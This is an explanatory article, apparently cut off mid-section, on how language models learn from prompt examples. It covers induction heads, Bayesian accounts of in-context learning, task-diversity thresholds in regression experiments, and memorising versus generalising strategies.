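# What Makes Language Models Learn Better or Worse from Examples in the Prompt

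## What is in-context learning, and what could a model be doing when it uses examples?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task by using examples or other information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a user who wants to sort film reviews by sentiment can paste in four reviews, write "positive" or "negative" after each, add a fifth with the answer left blank, and let the model continue the text. Each of the first four reviews, together with its answer, is a demonstration. The answer is its label, and the fifth review is the query.

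Neural networks ordinarily learn a task through changes to their weights, but demonstrations in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the prediction. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. This produces a base model. Developers then usually train the weights further so that the model follows instructions or satisfies human preferences, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. They can also fine-tune the weights on labelled examples of one particular task.

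Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared three ways of prompting it. Zero-shot prompting supplies an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot prompting adds one demonstration, and few-shot prompting adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They also tested seven smaller models, and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores was often wider for larger models.

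Brown and colleagues did not explain why the demonstrations helped. In a footnote, they kept their terms neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training. Practitioners have been less careful, and *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that they often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to be learning something new.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term even more broadly, for any case where earlier context improves later predictions, including instructions, role play and working out what a pronoun refers to. Few-shot learning from demonstrations is a narrow case on this view, but most of the experiments concern it.

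In-context learning also occurs outside text. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested commercial video generators on a colour transformation they had invented. Given the rule in words but no example, the Gemini Omni 1.1 model did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. In the still-image version of the task, one example lowered the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and going from one example to four lowered it further in 28.

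### Attention and induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because each head adds its contribution to the hidden state, researchers can trace a prediction back to particular heads, or disable a head and measure how much worse the model performs.

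One kind of attention head, the induction head, matters especially for learning from examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior on repeated text. The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position. The second uses that information to find the position after the earlier "cat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

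Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was causal for small models and correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured few-shot accuracy in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that it depended mostly on function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task. Researchers can extract that representation and add it to a run without demonstrations, and the model then performs the task. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but left function-vector heads intact, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion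 parameters fell about as much as when they disabled heads at random.

In contrast, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Continuing a sequence from its own repetitions is close to what an induction head does by definition, while many few-shot tasks require an answer that has not yet appeared in the prompt.

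### One prompt, four versions

We can examine what a model does with its demonstrations by comparing the versions of the film-review prompt below, which differ only in their labels.

| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
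| I wanted my money back. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Never dull from start to finish. | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Random labels are chosen by coin toss, so about half of them are right. Flipped labels are swapped consistently, so they contradict what the model already expects. Unrelated labels have no meaning for the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four things that demonstrations convey: the kind of input, the set of possible labels, the layout, and the mapping from inputs to labels. Random and flipped labels change only the mapping, while unrelated labels replace the label set but keep the mapping consistent.

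What might a model do with such a prompt? Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two possibilities. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a familiar task, then answers from its prior, meaning what it already expects from training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations themselves. The formal difference lies in whether the pairing of inputs with labels matters. Under pure recognition,

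$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> are the demonstrations' inputs and labels, *x*<sub>test</sub> is the query and *y* its answer. The right-hand side keeps the inputs and the labels but discards which label went with which input. Someone could shuffle the labels among the reviews and a pure recogniser would give the same answer.

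The model could also be copying surface patterns without understanding the task. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. When the demonstrations included the query itself, the model gave the label attached to it in most cases. The layout also repeats across demonstrations, and *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) treats such repeated features as patterns that reinforce themselves.

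The query in the table shares most of its words with a demonstration of the opposite sentiment, which separates copying from the other two.

| Version | Task recognition | Task learning | Copying the closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive | negative |
| Random | positive | a guess | negative |
| Flipped | positive | negative | positive |
| Unrelated | a guess | foo | bar |

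With correct labels, recognising a task and learning it from the examples lead to the same answer, so a good score on an ordinary few-shot test cannot show which one the model is doing. Random labels contain no rule to learn, except by chance. Unrelated labels such as "foo" stop a model from using its prior knowledge of the task, because nothing in training connects "foo" with praise. Real labels meet this condition only approximately. Pan and colleagues found that models tend to associate "0" with negative sentiment, so they reassigned their abstract labels at random for each prompt. A single query is weak evidence because a guess is right half the time, so experimenters average over hundreds.

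A real model may well do several of these things together. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored attention heads on how strongly their output points towards the task's labels in general (task recognition) and how strongly it favours the correct label over the others (task learning). Largely different heads scored high on each. The top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. The film prompt shows why this is plausible. At the last "Sentiment:", an induction head attends to the words that followed earlier occurrences, which include both "positive" and "negative". This narrows the answer to those two words but does not indicate which is correct.

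### Bayes' rule as a common language

When labels contradict the prior, the answer depends on how much weight each side gets. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. With tasks as the hypotheses,

$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{demonstrations}) = \frac{p(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{task}) \, p(\text{task})}{p(\text{demonstrations})}$$

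Here *p*(task) is the prior and the left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator is the same for every task and only makes the probabilities sum to one.

As an invented example, suppose a model must choose between ordinary sentiment labelling and the same task with the two labels swapped. The prior odds are 99 to 1 for the ordinary task, and under either task nine labels in ten follow the rule. Each flipped demonstration is then nine times as probable under the swapped task. After two of them the odds are 99 to 81, so the ordinary task is still more probable. After three they are 99 to 729, and the model's answer changes. If the labels are random, with two favouring each task, the factors cancel and the odds stay at 99 to 1. The same procedure therefore looks like recognition when the labels are random and like learning when they are consistently flipped.

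Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models come to do something equivalent as a by-product of pre-training. Documents hang together. A short biography runs from name to nationality to occupation, and predicting its next word well requires inferring what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. A model that has fitted its training text perfectly would predict

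$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \, d(\text{concept})$$

which is an average of the predictions under every concept, weighted by each concept's posterior. If a prompt pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", the weight moves to the name-to-nationality pattern, and after "Marie Curie was" GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

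Prompts made of demonstrations differ from natural text. No biography jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between demonstrations is misleading evidence about the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that inference can still find the right concept in a simplified world where each concept is a hidden Markov model, a set of probabilities for moving between unseen states that emit tokens. If each demonstration carries more information about the right concept than the joins obscure, the weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations help because they put more natural text between the joins.

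They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. It stayed flat when the training text came from a single concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. The second failure is expected under the theory, because the proof assumes that the model has already learned the prompt's concept. But the networks were trained on only five concepts, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on thousands. Fit to the training text also doesn't fully explain in-context accuracy. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted that text almost equally well, but the transformer scored 81% on the in-context task and the LSTM scored 96%.

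The Bayesian picture also makes recognition and learning harder to tell apart. A model might handle the "foo" and "bar" prompt by recognising a very general practice, such as using arbitrary codes for categories. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Their distinction is safest as a claim about behaviour, namely whether the answer changes when the pairing changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models, where it needs separate tests.

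### Two kinds of experiment

Researchers study these questions either by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks or by testing finished language models.

The first approach gives experimenters control over the training data. Xie and colleagues knew for certain that a concept was new to their model because they had generated all of its training text. Experimenters can also vary one property of the data while holding the rest fixed, and can separate in-context learning from in-weights learning, in which the model answers from input-label pairs stored in its weights regardless of the prompt. Such experiments can show that a property of the data causes a behaviour in that setting, but not that the same cause dominates in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

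Tests of finished models measure the systems that people use, but researchers usually don't know what was in the training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues faced this problem with video, so they invented some of their tasks. For the other tasks, they could only look at how the results changed as they added examples. When the difficulty was in the output format, one example brought most of the gain, as we would expect from recognition. Error sometimes fell more gradually when the model had to infer a rule, which is consistent with learning. They acknowledge that they cannot use such curves to distinguish recognition from learning without controlled changes to the examples.

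Differences in model size also make it harder to apply results from one kind of experiment to the other. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million weights, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling function-vector heads. In the larger models, disabling induction heads did less damage than disabling function-vector heads, so testing only the smallest model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

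## How many different tasks must a model train on before it can learn new ones?

The networks that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts absent from their training text, but that text came from only five concepts. Whether five thousand would have been enough depends on task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks in the training data. Task diversity is different from the amount of data, since a million prompts can come from five tasks or from a million tasks.

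Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks and held the amount of data fixed. They used linear regression, in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, because each task is just a list of weights. They could therefore count the tasks exactly, which is hard to do for the tasks in a large body of text. They could also calculate the best possible answer to any prompt and compare the model's answer with it.

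### The regression experiment

A task here is a vector *w* of eight numbers. A demonstration consists of an input *x*, also eight numbers, and a label

$$y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$$

where $w^\top x$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The noise has a variance of 0.25. A prompt holds up to 16 such pairs from a single task, and the model predicts each label from the current input and the pairs before it.

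Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* task vectors, taking each entry from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. They used only these vectors during training. Each training prompt combined one of them with fresh inputs and fresh noise, so no prompt appeared twice, even when *M* was small. Their larger transformer had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each, a total of 128 million prompts. That is two million prompts per task with 64 tasks, or about 7,800 per task with 16,384 tasks.

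They then tested each model on new prompts from the training tasks and on prompts from new tasks, whose vectors were drawn from the same normal distribution as the training vectors. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a simplified model, adding training tasks can raise the error on new tasks when the training and test tasks come from different distributions.

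### Two reference predictors

A model could answer these prompts in two quite different ways, and each has an exact formula. The memorising predictor keeps a list of the *M* training vectors and works out which of them the prompt probably came from. Its estimate of the task is an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each one explains the demonstrations:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

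Here σ² is the noise variance, and *E*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the squared errors that training vector *i* makes on the demonstrations so far. The formula is Bayes' rule with a prior that gives each training task a probability of 1/*M* and every other task a probability of zero. Because the weights depend exponentially on the errors, a few demonstrations usually put nearly all the weight on one vector.

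The generalising predictor fits a rule to the demonstrations themselves. In this setting it is ridge regression, which finds the weights that best fit the data while pulling them a little towards zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of the matrix *X* are the demonstrations' inputs, *y* is now the list of their labels, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula contains no training vectors. Ridge regression also applies Bayes' rule, but its prior is the whole normal distribution from which the experimenters drew their tasks.

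A one-dimensional example shows how much the memorising and ridge estimates can differ. Suppose the training tasks are *w* = +1 and *w* = −1, the new task is *w* = 0.2, and every demonstration is *x* = 1, *y* = 0.2. After one demonstration, the squared error is 0.64 for the first training task and 1.44 for the second. Dividing each error by 2σ² = 0.5, negating and exponentiating gives 0.278 and 0.056. Normalising these gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17, so the memorising estimate is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. The ridge estimate is 0.2 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.16.

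| Demonstrations | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.197 |

Each demonstration moves the memorising predictor further from the truth, because it adds evidence that +1 is a better explanation than −1, and the predictor has no third explanation available.

On a training task, the ranking reverses and the memorising estimate is more accurate. If the task is *w* = 1 and the first demonstration is *x* = 1, *y* = 1, the memorising estimate is 0.999 and the ridge estimate is only 0.80, because picking the right entry from a short list takes less evidence than estimating a number from scratch.

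### Where the behaviour changes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks nearly matched the memorising predictor's, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, and its error gradually approached that of ridge regression.

A gradual change has no obvious threshold, so Raventós and colleagues looked for one in the effect of additional data. They kept the list of tasks the same and raised the number of prompts per training step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. Up to a point between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the additional data made the model more specialised in its training tasks, as one would expect. Beyond that point, it made the model less specialised and brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training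 tasks. The crossover was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead and kept the original number of prompts per step.

They call this crossover the task diversity threshold. For a smaller transformer with 4 layers, it was near 2<sup>11.5</sup>, or about 2,900 tasks, and it stayed there when they trained on eight times as much data. They infer that the gradual change would become sudden with unlimited data per task. Below the threshold, training on a larger dataset with no new tasks makes a model worse at learning new tasks.

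Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks between two training tasks. They moved in small steps from one training vector to another, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured the error at each step. The midpoint is usually far from every training task. A model trained on 32 tasks did as badly there as the memorising predictor. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better, but not as well as ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression along the whole path.

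### Why success on new tasks means missing the training optimum

Training rewards a model only for its predictions on the *M* training tasks. The memorising predictor is the best possible one for that objective because its prior exactly matches those tasks. A model that behaves like ridge regression loses some accuracy on every training prompt, as in the case above, where ridge estimated 0.80 and the true value was 1. So a transformer that handles new tasks well has not fully optimised its training objective.

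At the threshold, the transformer was nearly as good as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising predictor was still much worse. With enough training vectors, the memorising predictor would always have one close to the new task, and its answers would approach those of ridge regression, but the threshold came before that point. The transformer was also not just using a blurred version of the list. Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing each training vector with a small cloud of nearby ones, and they chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. From 2<sup>13</sup> tasks upwards, the transformer still beat it.

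Another possible explanation is that the models would have ended up memorising the tasks with more training. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained small models for up to two million steps. Below the threshold, the models first approached ridge regression and then turned away from it. This turn came later when there were more tasks, after roughly twice as many steps when the number of tasks quadrupled. Above the threshold, the models kept approaching ridge regression until the end. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, although a finite run can't exclude a very late turn. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute a similar switch to how fast the two strategies form. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find one threshold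 set by these relative speeds and a higher one set by what the network can store.

In these experiments, the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues fits the transformers trained on few tasks but not those trained on many, which act as if their prior covered tasks they had never seen. The term "non-Bayesian" in the title of Raventós and colleagues' paper can mislead, because ridge regression is Bayesian, with a wider prior than the training set justifies. The transformers also seem to learn the shape of that wider prior. When the experimenters drew the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the threshold was again between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks, and above it the models approached the best predictor for that distribution.

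### What moves the threshold

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights a little at each training step, lowers the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently. But above the threshold, models with more weight decay imitated ridge regression less accurately.

Larger models need more tasks, at least up to a point. Either adding layers to the small transformer or widening its hidden state raised its threshold, but widening the larger transformer had no visible effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity still mattered at the small model's size but no longer did at the larger one's.

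The threshold also rises with the number of dimensions. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, it was roughly 2<sup>14</sup>, 2<sup>15</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup> training tasks, or about 2,000 per dimension. These tests used a 12-layer model, twice as many demonstrations as dimensions, and a constant signal-to-noise ratio. Three rough values are weak evidence for a law, but the contrast with the memorising predictor is large. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension, so a list of training tasks needs exponentially more entries to cover it equally well. With about a million training tasks, the memorising predictor fell further behind ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the transformer's gap stayed about the same.

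### An earlier case with scrambled images

Before the regression result, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had found a similar change in image classification, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and scrambled it to make each new task. A random matrix mixed the pixels of every image, and a random permutation reassigned the ten labels, so that in one task every 3 might carry the label 7. This let them generate as many tasks as they liked. A transformer read a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image.

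They separated three kinds of behaviour by comparing the model's accuracy at the start and end of a sequence. With few training tasks, the model was accurate from the first image on tasks it had trained on, and the demonstrations didn't improve its accuracy. With more tasks, accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on training tasks, which is task recognition in the sense of the previous section. With at least 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) tasks, accuracy also rose on tasks the model had never seen.

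By then the model had acquired a fairly general way to learn from labelled examples. Kirsch and colleagues trained it only on scrambled digits, then gave it 99 labelled images from a new task and asked it to label the hundredth. It was right 74% of the time on newly scrambled digits and 62% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images it had not trained on. Chance is 10%. An ordinary classifier trained by gradient descent on the same 99 images reached 70% and 51%. The model did poorly on photographs, reaching only 19% on the CIFAR10 collection.

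Task diversity was necessary in these experiments but not sufficient. An LSTM trained in the same way reached only 25% accuracy on the digits. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures, the amount of memory available while reading the sequence predicted success better than the number of weights did. Transformers have a lot of this memory because attention can reach every earlier position. The loss could stay almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before suddenly dropping, and this plateau grew longer with more tasks. Some runs with very many tasks were still on the plateau at the 50,000-step limit. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and using one fixed set of labels for part of every batch removed it.

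Kirsch and colleagues saw learning of new tasks only in their larger models, while Raventós and colleagues found that larger models must train on more tasks before they can learn new ones. These findings are compatible if a model must first be big enough to carry out the general method. Beyond that size, extra capacity may mainly make it easier to memorise the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues chose their 12-layer model so that it would be big enough to match ridge regression in 32 dimensions.

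### A solvable model with a much lower threshold

Full transformers are too complicated for an exact theory of the threshold, but a stripped-down version is not. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps, again on linear regression. Apart from one further term, its prediction for a query *x* is

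$$\hat{y} = x^\top \, \Gamma \left( \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i \right)$$

where ℓ is the number of demonstrations and Γ is a square matrix that training adjusts. The average in brackets is a rough estimate of the task vector, distorted by the way the inputs vary. If some inputs are always larger than others, for example, the average overstates their weights. The matrix Γ corrects the distortion, and the correction is the same for every task.

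To find the right Γ, the layer needs at least as many training tasks, *k*, as there are dimensions, *d*. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the training tasks miss some directions in the space of tasks, so training provides no information about what Γ should do there. A new task will generally have a component in those directions, and the layer will get that component wrong. Once *k* exceeds *d*, the training tasks cover every direction.

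Lu and colleagues made this precise for very large *d*. They measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For ridge regression the gap is zero, since it makes no use of stored tasks. For linear attention, with plentiful training prompts and long contexts, they derived

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\, c\right) & \text{if } \kappa < 1 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \kappa = \frac{k}{d}$$

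where ρ is the noise variance and *c* depends on the ratio of training data to prompt length. Without noise the gap is simply 1 − κ, the share of directions that the training tasks leave out. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions it is 0.5, on a scale where the labels have a variance of 1. The change comes when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions. With shorter prompts the gap does not vanish at that point, but it shrinks in proportion to *d*/*k* as tasks are added. The memorising predictor, in contrast, needs a number of tasks exponential in *d*.

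Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied almost the same layer and also concluded that a small number of tasks is enough. In their setup, however, each task appears in only one training prompt, so the number of tasks is also the number of prompts. In the worst case, where the inputs vary equally in all directions, their bound on the excess error is proportional to *d*² divided by the number of tasks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The *d*² arises because Γ has *d*² entries to estimate, and Lu and colleagues likewise need a number of training prompts proportional to *d*². When most of the variation in the inputs lies in a few directions, fewer tasks are enough.

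### Why the two figures are so far apart

In eight dimensions, the linear theory predicts that a model must train on about 8 tasks before it can learn new ones, while the larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, but the number of tasks per dimension is 1 in the theory and about 2,000 in the experiment.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each model can memorise. In eight dimensions, the linear layer's matrix Γ has 64 entries and is the same for every task, so the layer cannot store a list of training vectors or compare them with a prompt. It fails on new tasks only when its training leaves some directions uncovered. A list of 16,384 vectors with eight entries each contains about 131,000 numbers. A transformer with 8 layers and a hidden state of 128 numbers has well over a million weights,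 so it has room for such a list, and for a long time memorising is an alternative to learning the general rule.

In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) trained two simple attention models on the same data. The first worked directly on 32 input numbers and had about 1,000 weights in its attention matrix. The second expanded the input into 559 fixed features and had about 312,000 weights in its matrix. After training on 1.2 million prompts from only 24 tasks, the second model had a lower error than the first on the training tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354).

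But architecture can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers, with ordinary attention and additional layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. These models also closed the gap when the number of tasks was near the number of dimensions or somewhat below it. This should not have happened if nonlinearity alone raised the threshold by a factor of 2,000.

Part of the remaining discrepancy comes from different definitions of the threshold. Lu and colleagues looked for the point where errors on new and old tasks become similar. Raventós and colleagues used a stricter criterion, the point where additional data no longer moves the model towards memorising. Their transformer already outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks after training on somewhat more than 64 tasks, or eight per dimension.

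The amount of training data also differed. In 20 dimensions, the nonlinear transformers of Lu and colleagues trained on 4,000 distinct prompts, or 200 per task when there were 20 tasks. Raventós and colleagues generated 128 million, or 16 million per task if there are only eight. With that many prompts per task, a model has far more opportunity to learn the tasks individually. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates this effect. When a fixed share of the training data was divided among an increasing number of rare tasks, the models switched away from retrieving stored tasks, and wider models did so at higher task counts (32 for the narrowest and about 390 for the widest). When each rare task kept the same share of the data, the models continued to retrieve stored tasks at every task count tested, up to 256.

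## What decides where memorising gives way to learning?

The regression experiments showed how many training tasks transformers need before they start to handle new ones, but not why they need that many. A network might lack the capacity to store all its training tasks, or it might have the capacity but learn the general rule first because storing many tasks takes longer. Both explanations predict that more tasks would lead to more generalising, so the number of tasks can't show which is right. Researchers have had to track models during training and intervene in the process to learn more.

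### Loss against complexity

The memorising predictor has the lowest error on the training tasks, yet many transformers behave like the generalising predictor first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this by a preference for simple solutions. They apply Bayes' rule to the strategies themselves. On their account, a transformer's output is a weighted average of what the memorising and generalising predictors would answer, and the weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

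$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of training steps, *L*<sub>G</sub> and *L*<sub>M</sub> are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and *K*<sub>G</sub> and *K*<sub>M</sub> are their complexities. Memorising dominates when η is positive and generalising when it is negative.

The first term is the evidence from training. Memorising fits the training tasks better, so the evidence for it keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of training steps, because a network's loss tends to fall as a power of training time. The second term penalises complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. Nobody can compute that length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with several tools and used the size of the smallest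 file as an estimate. The memorising predictor's file includes the training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks.

Early in training the penalty outweighs the evidence and the model generalises. Later the evidence catches up. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the two strategies have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

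In an invented example, suppose α is 0.5, which makes the outer exponent 2, and the denominator is 0.1. If the numerator is 100, the switch to memorising comes after a million steps. If additional tasks double the numerator to 200, the switch comes after four million. The delay therefore grows faster than the penalty. It also grows as the two predictors' losses get closer, and if the losses are equal, the switch never happens.

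Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on transformers trained on linear regression, a two-label classification task and an urn task. In the urn task, the model sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next. They fitted the formula's three constants, α, β and γ, to some combinations of task count and training time, then predicted the outputs for the others. Across 72 sets of runs, which varied the network's width, the prompt length and the task dimension, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. Agreement in classification averaged 0.92, and the rank correlation in the urn task averaged 0.97.

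The time of the switch also grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, as predicted, although the last two measured points departed from the curve. Even with many urns, the models drifted slowly towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues contrast this with Raventós and colleagues' claim that more training above the threshold only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. In Raventós and colleagues' small models, the time before the turn away from ridge regression grew more slowly than the number of tasks. This also seems to conflict with the formula, but they timed the start of the turn, while the formula gives its halfway point.

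The account explains the effect of network size less well. Networks with wider feedforward blocks (the layers between the attention layers, which process each position separately) memorised more. The formula reproduces this only because the fitted value of β falls as the width grows, so it describes the effect of size without deriving it. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted outputs only on prompts from the training tasks and left predictions for new tasks to later work.

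### Four strategies for a Markov chain

In a November 2026 paper in *Physical Review X*, Gibson and colleagues studied the network's internal workings instead. Each of their tasks is a Markov chain, which moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. With ten states, a chain is a table of 100 probabilities, ten for each current state. Gibson and colleagues drew *K* such tables at random, one for each training task, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states.

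A model can use both how often each state occurs in a sequence and how often one state follows another. Suppose the model has seen 200 states, 30 of which were B. The current state is A, which has occurred 20 times before and was followed by B 12 times. With a small correction for limited data, the overall frequency of B gives a probability of (30 + 1)/(200 + 10) = 0.15 that B comes next. Counting only the states that followed A, with the same correction, gives (12 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.43.

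A model that has stored its training chains can also use either kind of evidence to identify which chain produced the sequence, then look up the answer in the stored table. With two kinds of evidence and two ways to use each, there are four strategies.

| Phase | Evidence from the sequence | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| G<sub>1</sub> | Frequency of each state | That frequency |
| G<sub>2</sub> | Frequency of each pair of neighbouring states | What usually followed the current state |
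| M<sub>1</sub> | Frequency of each state | Stored table of the matching chain |
| M<sub>2</sub> | Frequency of each pair of neighbouring states | Stored table of the matching chain |

Gibson and colleagues call these four "phases" because the transformer's behaviour matched one of them at almost every point in training and at every task count they tried, from 8 to 1,024 chains. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already reported the same four, and used them to argue that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms rather than a single ability.

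Memorising needs a much shorter prompt than learning does. With 128 training chains, an ideal M<sub>2</sub> predictor nearly reaches its best accuracy after about 100 states. An ideal G<sub>2</sub> predictor, which has to estimate the table from scratch, needs about 10,000 states to reach comparable accuracy. In sequences of 256 states, a network therefore has a lot to gain from storing the training chains, if it can.

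### The two circuits

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each phase by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. G<sub>2</sub> relies on a statistical version of the induction head. As in an ordinary induction head, the first layer copies the previous state and the second finds matches, but this second layer averages the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. That average gives the frequencies G<sub>2</sub> uses. The circuit stores no information about particular chains, so it works on new ones.

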